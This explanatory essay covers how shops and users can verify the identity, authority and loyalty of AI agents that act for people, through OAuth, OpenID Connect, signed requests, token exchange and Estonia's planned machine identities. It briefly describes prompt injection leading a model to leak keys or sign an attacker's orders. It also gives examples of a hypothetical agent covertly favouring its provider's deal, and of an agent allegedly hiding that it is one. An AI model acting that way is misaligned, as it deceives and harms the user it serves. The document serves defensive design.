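# Establishing the provenance and loyalty of AI agents that act for users

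## What has to be shown before an agent can be trusted to act for someone

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work out the steps towards a goal and then carries them out by calling other programs, filling in web pages or sending messages. People use agents to book travel, buy goods and manage accounts. Whoever receives an agent's request, such as a shop or a bank, must decide whether to honour it when it arrives from software and supposedly comes from a person. The user also has to worry about whether the agent is working for her or for someone else.

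An agent's provenance is who made it, who runs it, and what software and model it consists of. Loyalty means acting in the user's interests within the task she delegated, even when they conflict with those of the agent's provider or a third party. Engineers have mostly worked on provenance and on limiting what an agent may do, using tools they first developed for human logins and ordinary web applications. Lawyers have dealt with loyalty for much longer, through the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

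### Alice's order

Suppose Alice tells an agent to buy a certain item for under $500. The agent searches, chooses a seller and sends it an order. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use a purchase like this to show how an agent can follow its instructions and still let its user down.

Alice is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company that built the agent and runs it for her. The provider often uses a language model from another company, the model maker. The shop is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the request. A company can have two of these roles, as when a model maker sells its own shopping agent.

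The shop needs to know whom it is dealing with, whether Alice will stand by the order, and who pays if she does not. Under agency law, a third party has to know that a principal exists before it can judge whether to do business with her. Riedl and Desai call the lack of this knowledge the disclosure problem, and observe that computer science's usual account of an agent includes only the user and the software. The provider needs to know that the instruction came from Alice and not from someone who has broken into her account. The model maker normally has no dealings with the shop, but its training shapes what the agent does, so the others may want to know which model is in use. Alice has the most at stake, though she often sees less than the others. She needs to know that the agent is the one she signed up for, that it kept to her limits, and that it looked for a good deal for her.

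### Four separate claims

For the purchase to be sound, four things have to be true:

- the agent is the one it appears to be, and a known party runs it (identity);
- Alice gave it the authority to place this order (authority);
- the software and model now running are the ones named (software);
- the agent is serving Alice's interests (loyalty).

Provenance covers the identity claim and the software claim. In ordinary cases, some of the four claims can be true while others are false, so proof of one does not prove the rest.

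The shop may confirm that an order comes from a well-known provider's agent when Alice had asked only for a price comparison. The agent's identity is then confirmed, but it has no authority to buy. The reverse happens if Alice wants the purchase and gives the agent her shop password. The shop sees a valid login but cannot tell that software placed the order, let alone whose software it was. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that handing over credentials has quickly become common and that consumer services may struggle to tell the agent from the human.

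The software claim can fail on its own if an intruder alters the program on a genuine provider's servers, or if the provider quietly switches to a cheaper model, while the keys and Alice's permission remain valid. If a thief gets into Alice's account and runs the genuine, unaltered agent, the software claim holds but the agent lacks her authority. Alice might also write a small agent herself and run it on her laptop. It could serve her perfectly, but the shop would not know what it was.

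The question "which agent is this?" also has several correct answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (with its instructions, tools and credentials), the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and two companies may deploy the same model with very different results. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, gives the shop no cryptographic assurance that the running model matches the description. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of what software is running, is meant to provide some of that assurance.

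### What loyalty adds

Obedience is too weak a test of whether an agent can be trusted to act for someone. In Riedl and Desai's example, Alice asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has obeyed Alice, and she may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, but a human agent who did this would breach the legal duty of loyalty.

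The price an agent pays does not show whether it acted loyally either. Riedl and Desai also imagine a principal who allows up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service $75, and the agent pays the $95 because the postal service has had problems lately. They expect the law to treat that choice as reasonable and authorised. In both cases the agent chose the more expensive option within the limit, but they differ in whose interest the extra money served, which a receipt does not record.

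Competence is separate from loyalty. An agent that misses the $425 offer because it searches badly costs Alice the same $25 without favouring anyone. This kind of failure falls under what Riedl and Desai call the errant tool problem. One of their examples is a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs.

General alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, comes closer but is still not enough. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent trained this way could truthfully report that it had found the item for $450, cause no harm of the kind such training usually covers, and still leave Alice worse off. Riedl and Desai stress that, besides the agent and the seller, there is often a company that deploys the agent and can steer it. They propose that developers widen honesty and harmlessness to include loyalty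 and disclosure. That seems right but incomplete, since the developer may itself be the party with the deal. Loyalty also does not guarantee good conduct towards everybody else. An agent can serve a fraudster faithfully, which is why a principal's authority never overrides the law.

The word "loyalty" needs some care when the agent is a program. A human agent consents to the relationship and can face fines or prison for abusing it, and Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. A program cannot benefit from a commission, so when it is disloyal someone else profits, whether the provider, a seller or an attacker. Asking about its loyalty therefore means asking whose interests shaped its choices.

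### Signatures and logins

Most methods for checking agents rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a public key that is mathematically linked to it. A program combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. If someone later changes $450 to $4,500 in the message, the check fails. The check does not show whether the message is true or who holds the private key. Someone has to vouch for the key's holder separately, and a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures.

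Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation settles what they may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that when an agent acts for a user, a service has to authenticate both the agent's software and the human user, and record what the user meant to delegate.

### How OAuth gives an agent limited access

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving an application a person's password so that it can use another service on her behalf. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user cannot shut out one application without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes everything the password protects. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential,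 an access token, which lets it use the service only for a stated set of actions, called the token's scope.

In OAuth's vocabulary Alice is the resource owner, the agent is the client and the shop's ordering system is the resource server. The shop also runs an authorisation server, which checks Alice's consent and issues tokens. The usual route to a token is the authorisation-code flow:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorisation server. The request carries the agent's client identifier, the scope it wants (permission to place orders, say), a return address and a code challenge. To make the challenge, the agent generates a long random string, the code verifier, and puts it through a one-way function: challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)).
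2. The authorisation server logs Alice in and asks whether she agrees. Her password goes to the shop and never to the agent.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent's return address with an authorisation code, which should expire within ten minutes.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorisation server, together with the verifier. If it has credentials of its own, it authenticates itself too.
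5. The server applies the same function to the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. It also checks that it issued the code to this client and return address. If everything matches, it issues the access token.

The agent then attaches the token to its order, and the ordering system checks that the token is valid and covers the request. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot use it, because he cannot work out the verifier from the challenge. The verifier began as an extension to OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of OAuth 2.0's successor, requires the verifier with narrow exceptions and drops the option of exchanging a user's password for a token.

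An OAuth access token is decent but limited evidence of authority. Each authorisation server defines its own scopes, and a plain permission to place orders doesn't include a spending limit, such as $500. Later extensions, such as token exchange, can record more about who is acting for whom.

The evidence of identity is weaker. Access tokens are often bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. Hardt acknowledged that OAuth 2.0 itself gives the resource server no way to check that a token came from the client it was issued to. The shop can therefore confirm a permission without knowing who is using it. Hardt and colleagues now recommend sender-constrained tokens, where the sender must also prove that it knows a secret bound to the token. Practice lags well behind this recommendation. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API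 keys, fixed strings that open a service to anyone who has them, and only 21.9% give agents an identity of their own.

### OpenID Connect and federation

Hardt and colleagues describe OAuth as "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". An access token lets the agent order things, but it does not prove who Alice is. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) specifies a layer on top of OAuth that supplies this proof.

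If the shop lets customers log in with their email accounts, it sends Alice to the email company, which authenticates her and returns an ID token, a signed package of statements about the login. The required fields include the issuer (`iss`), an identifier for Alice that the issuer never reassigns to another user (`sub`), the application that should accept the token (`aud`) and an expiry time (`exp`). Without the `aud` field, a dishonest site could reuse the ID token from Alice's login there to log in as her at the shop.

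The shop now accepts another organisation's word about who someone is, an arrangement called identity federation. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes a model in which one provider can authenticate users for many separately run relying parties. Each connection requires a trust agreement, which two organisations can make directly or a federation authority can manage for many. The guidelines do not cover the details of authorisation. From a federated login, the shop learns that the email company recognised Alice at a certain moment, but not whether Alice or software working in her session then placed the order. Sakimura and colleagues define the end-user as a "Human participant".

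### The assumptions behind these standards

OAuth's designers assumed the user would be at a screen. Hardt had the user review a client's request and then approve or refuse it, which suits someone connecting a photo-printing service to her album. But Alice's agent may be working at night when it discovers that it needs another permission. NIST expects consent fatigue if the agent asks her every time, and compares this to attacks in which criminals flood a user with login prompts until she approves one. South sees a difficulty in the instruction itself. A click on a button is a clear act that a service can record, but a user may instead forward a long email thread, or upload a scanned invoice with a spoken command, and the agent has to infer how much she has authorised.

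OAuth's designers also expected the client to already have an identifier at the authorisation server, typically because its developer had registered it by hand. But an agent looking for the best price may reach a shop that its provider has never dealt with. Dynamic registration lets software register itself on the spot, but South warns that an open registration point creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The shop then has an identifier for the agent but nobody to hold responsible. Hardt and colleagues leave verifying a client's operator outside OAuth's scope, and advise those running servers to consider how sure they are of a client before allowing it to do anything risky.

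Older practice tended to assume that software was predictable rather than require it. A printing service with access to photographs would print photographs, so the scope of its access was a fair guide to what it would do. NIST notes that agents can try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. The same model can also respond differently to the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues argue, a credential that shows what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes the older practice as "Authenticate once, trust for the session". That practice fits badly when an agent's behaviour can change within the session. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, left open whether an agent's identity should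 stay fixed or change with each task.

Specialists disagree about how far existing identity standards can serve agents. South finds that OAuth 2.1 works well within a single trust domain, such as one company's systems, while the user is present, but may fall short across organisations or when the agent works on alone. NIST wants developers to build on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending identity systems made for humans will not be enough, and that agents need a design from first principles. Their own review of the standards supports a weaker claim, because it finds that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, and this covers Alice's order to one agent. The harder cases arise when the shop and the provider have no existing relationship, or when the agent passes part of the job to another agent.

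## Naming an agent and proving that a request comes from it

A shop that has never dealt with Alice's provider must identify her agent mostly from the request itself. Browsers and other programs describe themselves to websites in a line of text called the user-agent string, but a program can send any string its developer likes. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet technology, reproduces a complaint in which Amazon alleges that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser identified itself as Google Chrome. The shop can therefore rely on an agent's name only if the agent can prove that the name belongs to it.

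### From identifier to signed request

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for proving that a request comes from a particular agent. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work at companies including Amazon's cloud business AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft combines existing standards and adds no new protocol. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted it, and by September 2026 the group had replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

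The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a model of everything an organisation needs to identify its agents and control their access. The July 2026 version arranges these functions in a stack. Each agent has an identifier, which a credential ties to a cryptographic key. The provisioning layer supplies and renews credentials, and the agent uses them in the authentication layer to prove its identity. Authorisation and monitoring sit above these layers, and policy and compliance checks run alongside every layer. The order matters because a shop cannot enforce a spending limit on an agent it cannot tell apart from others.

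Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, which is running software with an identity separate from any person's. They require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, an address that is unique within a trust domain (the systems that rely on the same issuer of identities). In SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used version of this format, Alice's agent might be `spiffe://provider.example/shopping-agent`. The identifier has to stay the same for as long as the workload's identity lasts because permissions and audit records refer to it.

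Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential. The issuer signs a statement that a public key belongs to the agent's identifier, and the agent keeps the matching private key. In WIMSE, this statement can be a certificate for encrypted connections or a Workload Identity Token that travels with a request. SPIFFE also allows a bearer token, which a thief can use until it expires. Every credential must have an expiry time, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend a short one.

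Before issuing a credential, the provisioning system checks the agent and its surroundings, which may include data from the hosting platform, the software's configuration, or evidence from the hardware. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026) describe how companies already do this for other software. A workload uses its platform's credentials to authenticate to an identity provider, which then issues credentials for the service the workload needs, so developers have no secret to store. Renewal is automatic and works the same way. If the operator stops renewing an agent's credentials, the agent soon loses access, and nobody has to circulate a list of cancelled keys. But Kasselman and colleagues do not prescribe any particular check, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have passed very different checks.

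They call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, though many organisations still run their agents on them. Such a key does not identify the agent, usually lasts a long time and is awkward to replace.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model any access to credentials. An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages and messages the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. If the private key were in the model's context, such instructions could cause the model to reveal it. The model does not need the key, because it only produces text that helps select the next call, and ordinary program code can then add the credential and send the request. This protects the key from theft, but an attacker who has taken over the model's choices could still get the program to sign an order for them.

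To authenticate, the agent can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. This works well inside one company's network. But many websites sit behind proxies and load balancers that end the encrypted connection and open a new one, and the agent's proof does not carry over. A signature on the request itself survives the journey. With HTTP Message Signatures, in the form that the WIMSE group has specified, Alice's order would go through these steps:

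1. The agent computes a hash of the order's contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
2. It lists the parts of the request that it wants to protect, including the hash, the path on the shop's site and its own Workload Identity Token.
3. It signs this list with its private key and attaches the signature.
4. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the token and takes the agent's public key from it. With that key it checks the signature on the request, and it recomputes the hash from the order it received.

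The shop has to check which parts of the request the signature covers. Kasselman and colleagues point out that `@request-target` typically contains only the path and query, such as `/orders?item=12`, not the shop's host name. If the agent leaves the host name out of the signature, a dishonest shop could forward the signed order to another shop with the same path, and the signature would still pass. Someone could also send the same order twice. Short lifetimes and a unique identifier for each message reduce these risks.

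### Signatures on the open web

Step 4 assumes that the shop already trusts the issuer of the agent's token. That is reasonable within a company or between partners, but Alice's agent may visit dozens of shops that have no arrangement with its provider. Web Bot Auth addresses this by linking the provider's keys to its web domain. Engineers at the network company Cloudflare first proposed it, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. The provider publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own site. Each request names that site in a header, and the signature includes a creation time, an expiry time and a label for its purpose. The shop can fetch the keys and check the signature without any earlier contact with the provider.

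Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature but requires Visa's approval for each agent that takes part. Merchants check signatures against keys that Visa makes available. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send data that helps the merchant recognise the customer and take the payment.

A valid Web Bot Auth signature shows the shop that someone with a key published by provider.example signed this request for this shop a short time ago. The shop can then treat the provider's agents differently from unknown bots, and block an impostor who merely copies the provider's name. If the agent causes trouble, the shop knows which domain to complain to.

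The signature does not show that Alice wanted the order or what she was willing to pay. A hijacked agent can put an equally valid signature on an attacker's order. A fraudster can register a domain and publish keys there, so the check gives the shop a consistent name but does not show that the company behind it is honest. The basic form of Web Bot Auth doesn't have to cover the contents of the request, so a shop that wants proof of the price must require a signature over the hash of the order. Visa's approval adds some assurance about the provider, but the shop still needs separate evidence of what Alice authorised.

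A missing signature says even less. The request may have come from a person, or from an agent whose provider chose not to sign.

### What the name refers to

Otsuka and colleagues' distinction between a model, a configured agent and a running process matters in practice here because each scheme attaches its names at a different level. A key on provider.example identifies the provider. The provider might use the same key to sign for all its products and customers, and then the shop could not tell Alice's agent from a stranger's.

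Client ID Metadata Documents, an extension to OAuth, usually identify a product. The client identifier is a web address where the authorisation server finds the application's display name, return addresses and other details that a developer would otherwise have registered in advance. This partly addresses South's concern that open registration fills servers with anonymous clients, because whoever controls the web address has published the details. But if a million people use the same shopping agent, they may all appear under one client identifier.

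Companies that run many agents need more specific names than that. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) describes platforms on which a business creates a separate agent for each chat channel, code repository or automated process. The employee who sets up an agent usually has no authority to arrange credentials at the outside services it will use. In practice, the business ends up with one credential for all its agents, and the services cannot tell which agent did what.

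Carleton, who works at Anthropic, published his first version in August 2026. The November version, by Carleton and colleagues (2026), also has authors from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. It is an exploratory draft that does not represent the position of any of these employers. Under the scheme, the customer's administrator sets up trust once by configuring an outside service's authorisation server to accept statements from the agent platform. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent that needs access, and the agent exchanges this statement for an access token. The server does not reject an agent merely because the agent is new to it.

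In an example from Carleton's August version, the statement's issuer is `https://acme.agents.platform.example`, an address that the platform uses for only one customer. The subject is an identifier ending in `agent/7f3d9a2e`. Other fields give a display name ("Support Triage Agent"), a group, a role and the chat channel where the agent works. The statement expires after five minutes. The outside service decides what each group or role may do. It must not infer anything from the identifier, which the platform never changes or reassigns. If staff rename the agent, it keeps its permissions and history, and a later agent cannot inherit them by taking the old name.

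The identifier belongs to the configured agent, so a platform could change the model behind the agent without changing the identifier. Detecting that change takes a different kind of evidence, usually from hardware. The identifier may also fail to distinguish an agent from its subagents, the helpers it starts for part of a job. A shop can tell a price-comparison helper from its parent if the provider runs the helper as a separate workload with its own identifier, but not if the helper runs inside the parent's program and uses the parent's credentials.

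More specific names make it easier to trace a mistake to one agent, but a lasting name for each user's agent also lets shops track that user. The Workload Authorization Grant would not help Alice yet, because Carleton and colleagues cover only agents that act on their own behalf and leave access on behalf of a user to other mechanisms.

### Who vouches for the name

Under the Workload Authorization Grant, the outside service relies on the platform to identify the agent that is calling. The platform is in a good position to do this, since it created the agent and runs it. But no independent party checks the platform's statement, and an intruder who obtained the signing key for one customer could produce valid statements about agents that do not exist. Carleton limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer.

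A private registry such as Visa's puts an outside company between the agent's provider and the merchant. Visa can refuse a provider or remove it later, so merchants don't have to investigate every new agent themselves. But Visa also has a commercial stake in which agents can pay and how. If Visa has not approved an honest provider, that provider's agent may still look like an unknown bot to a merchant that relies on Visa's list.

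Estonia plans to have the state vouch for the link between an agent and a person. The prime minister announced in June 2026 that AI agents would get official digital identities. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, says the plan gives agents no new rights or legal personhood, although Bloomberg used the phrase "legal rights" for bots in its headline. He stresses that this is his personal account of public discussions, not government policy, and the design may still change.

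Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registries, banks and pharmacies use to label their records. The code is not secret and does not give access to anything by itself, because people prove who they are with separate keys and PINs. Estonians already use these codes to act for one another. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. The tax office can see that she is not the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. If the company gives the same work to an AI agent today, the tax office sees only the company's login.

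Under the design Ilves describes, a person could request a linked machine identity. It would have the same format as a personal code but come from a separate series, probably starting with 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register with a link to its owner. The owner could then attach mandates to it, just as a company now grants rights to its accountant. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's point that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day and needs a single identity to entrust to all of them, so the identity would not belong to a particular piece of software.

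An Estonian machine identity would let the shop trace the order to a real person who had chosen to let software act for her. The other schemes do not provide this link; a signature from provider.example, for instance, carries no information about Alice. The machine identity alone would not show which of her agents sent the order or who built that agent, so a shop that wanted to know both would also need evidence from the provider. A state register works best in a country where everyone already has a digital identity that services recognise. The United States has no equivalent of Estonia's personal code, although its draft AI AGENT Act provides for a registry.

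### Whether an agent has to declare itself

All these schemes depend on the agent's provider wanting the shop to know that a request comes from an agent. According to Amazon, Perplexity did not want this. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance in the user-agent string, and allow them only into the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet agent worked inside customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not tell the agent's activity from a person's.

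Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises the two positions. Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so if Alice may shop on Amazon, her agent may too. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel companies, which identify themselves to restaurants and airlines and accept a refusal. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Perplexity accuses Amazon of gatekeeping. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so even a provider with nothing else to hide has a reason not to identify its agent.

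Amazon sued in November 2025 and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August.

The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical facts before the judges. Comet runs on the user's own machine and, like any browser, requests pages from Amazon. When the user gives the agent a task, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's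 servers and receives instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

The court did not decide whether an agent may conceal what it is. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the opinion is narrow. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and connects to the shop from there, since the court relied heavily on where Comet runs.

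Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the damage that agents could do inside their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the technical facts differed from what Perplexity told the court, the reasoning of the August ruling may no longer apply.

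Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the assistant cannot see people's passwords and that anything they share goes into secure storage. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to.

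That notice shows that the duty to declare an agent on Amazon's site now rests largely on Amazon's contract with the customer, even though the provider decides whether the agent identifies itself. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A customer like Alice could then breach a shop's terms because of an agent setting she never saw.

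## How a person's authority is written into a token

An agent that identifies itself honestly still has to show that Alice allowed it to order. An OAuth access token can carry that permission, because the authorisation server issues it only after she agrees. But if the token names Alice and not the agent, the shop cannot tell that software is using her authority.

### What the shop's log records

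Suppose the agent places the $450 order at 2.14 a.m., while Alice is asleep. The log entry the shop finds the next morning depends on how the agent got access.

| How the agent got access | Customer in the log | Who placed the order, according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gave it her password | Alice | Alice |
| It has a token that names only Alice | Alice | Alice |
| It has a token that names Alice and the agent | Alice | provider.example's shopping agent, for Alice |

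The first two cases are impersonation and the third is delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. An agent that impersonates Alice has her rights within some context, and the shop cannot distinguish it from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the shop can see that it is acting for her. An impersonation token can still be much safer than a password, since the server can limit it to certain actions, a short period or a single use, but the log shows only Alice.

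South finds that agents now often impersonate their users, for example by operating a browser in a way that outside services cannot detect. If Alice disputes an order, the shop cannot tell from its log whether she, her agent or a thief placed it, and if the agent misbehaves, the shop may have to block Alice's whole account. When Alice instead delegates authority to the agent, the shop can refuse that agent and let her carry on shopping.

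Some ordinary OAuth tokens fall between these cases because they include the identifier of the application that requested them, so the shop at least knows that an application was involved. For the second identity, South accepts either such a field (`azp`, for "authorised party") or the `act` field that Jones and colleagues defined for the purpose. But an application's identifier often covers a whole product with many users.

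### Exchanging two tokens for one

Token exchange allows a program to hand an authorisation server the tokens it has and get back a new one for a particular purpose. For Alice's order it could work like this:

1. Alice logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her, called the subject token. This token can include a `may_act` field, which names the agent as a party that may act for her.
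2. The agent obtains a token that represents itself, called the actor token. The provider's identity system could issue this one.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server. It also names the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens. It can compare the agent with the `may_act` field and apply rules of its own.
5. If everything is in order, the server issues a token with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent attaches this token to its order.

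The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, because the server has no second identity to include. Even if the agent sends both, the server may issue a new token that doesn't name both identities. A provider can therefore follow the standard and still leave the shop with a log that shows only Alice.

Decoded, the token for Alice's order might contain the following:

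```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://provider.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://provider.example/shopping-agent"
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, here the shop's authorisation server, which signs the token.
- `aud` is the audience, here the shop's ordering system.
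- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10 a.m. UTC on 5 December 2026.
- `sub` is the subject, Alice. The shop's own customer number is enough, and the token does not need to contain her name.
- `scope` is what the token permits, which is to place orders.
- `act` is the actor, the agent. It has an issuer of its own because two providers might use the same name for different agents.

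If this agent passed the job to another one, the server could nest one `act` field inside another to keep the history.

The `act` field shows that someone is acting for Alice, but the actor could be a person, as in one of Jones and colleagues' examples, where it is `admin@example.com`. McGuinness (2026) points out in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't classify types of actor or give a consistent way to represent them across different kinds of token. A shop with special rules for AI agents would have to agree with each provider on how to recognise them.

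The scope is also very broad, since `orders:create` does not include the $500 limit. A request that lists several services is broader still, because it asks for every scope at every service. An agent that asks to place orders and read past purchases at three shops is asking for both permissions at all three, even if it needs the purchase history from only one. Jones and colleagues advise developers to be careful about how much they request.

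A long task can also outlast the user's login. Alice's login may last an hour, while the agent may need two weeks to find a good price. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent trades for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect servers to leave refresh tokens out of most exchanges but allow them where an agent has to work after the user has gone.

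An exchange also does not create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Alice cancels the original, the new token may keep working until it expires, unless the server's developers have built a way to pass the cancellation on. Short lifetimes reduce this risk, but a successful renewal shows only that the server still accepts the agent's credential. Alice may no longer want the agent to buy the item, for example because she has already bought it elsewhere.

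The `sub` field identifies one person, so an agent that shops for Alice and her brother needs a separate token for each of them and has to pick the right one for each order. If it attaches Alice's token to her brother's order, every check succeeds and the log records a normal purchase by Alice. The standard has no field for a purchase that both must approve, so the shop or the provider would have to add one.

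### A delegation that the user signs

Jones and colleagues wrote mainly for services that call other services. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), published nine months before South's white paper, adapts OAuth and OpenID Connect to AI agents. Its framework uses three tokens and is meant to let a shop verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent needs.

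| Token | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The OpenID provider, the organisation that logs Alice in | Information about Alice |
| Agent-ID token | Not specified, but the shop can verify it through the OpenID provider | The agent's identifier and, if wanted, its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | Alice | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when or how the permission ends |

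The user ID token is the one OpenID Connect already uses for logins. For the agent-ID token, Alice registers her agent with the OpenID provider, or the agent's provider registers it in the background when she creates the agent.

South and colleagues illustrate the agent-ID token with the example of a doctor who sends an agent into a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with basic credentials that do not list its limits, and the portal gives it everything a doctor would see, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a human to review the video.

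To check Alice's order, the shop would verify the user ID token and the agent-ID token with the OpenID provider. It would then check Alice's signature on the delegation token and confirm that the delegation token refers to exactly those two ID tokens. The reference can be a hash, so nobody can attach Alice's permission to a different agent. Finally, the shop would check that the permission is still valid and covers the order.

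Alice's signature is the main difference from token exchange, where the authorisation server signs and the shop relies on the server's statement that she agreed. Her own signature would be better evidence if she controls the key. But someone who logs in through OpenID Connect normally has no signing key. South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI or Google could act as the OpenID provider for their agents without changing anything for the user. The same company might then confirm who Alice is, run her agent and hold her key. Her signature would then prove little more than that the company had used the key.

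The framework's reliance on OpenID providers also reduces privacy, as South and colleagues acknowledge, because the provider can see which services each agent visits and build a profile of its user. Alice may also have to sign in to each service separately. The agent could skip these sign-ins by presenting the tokens directly, but the shop would then be less sure that the tokens are still current. South and colleagues also discuss an alternative, W3C Verifiable Credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to a service without going through a central provider. The holder can reveal only the facts that a shop needs. Renewing and cancelling these credentials on a large scale would take extra work, whereas OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for this.

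South and colleagues also propose separate credentials for different parts of a user's life, such as work and home. A shop could then refuse a private order made with a work credential. They hope this would also stop an agent from using work documents to fill in private forms. That seems optimistic, because the service that receives the form can check the credential but usually cannot see where the agent found the information.

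### From plain language to access rules

Alice will probably tell the agent to spend less than $500 and stay out of her work account, rather than write a scope such as `orders:create`. South and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit in such instructions. Task scoping restricts what the agent may do, such as buying one item. Resource scoping restricts which accounts, files and services it may use.

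South and colleagues argue that resource limits should be the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. If the agent has no access to Alice's work account, an attacker who deceives the model still cannot get it to spend from that account. Task limits are harder to write as rules, and words like "sensitive" can mean different things in different situations. So the researchers treat plain-language instructions as useful guidance for the model but too unreliable to be the only protection.

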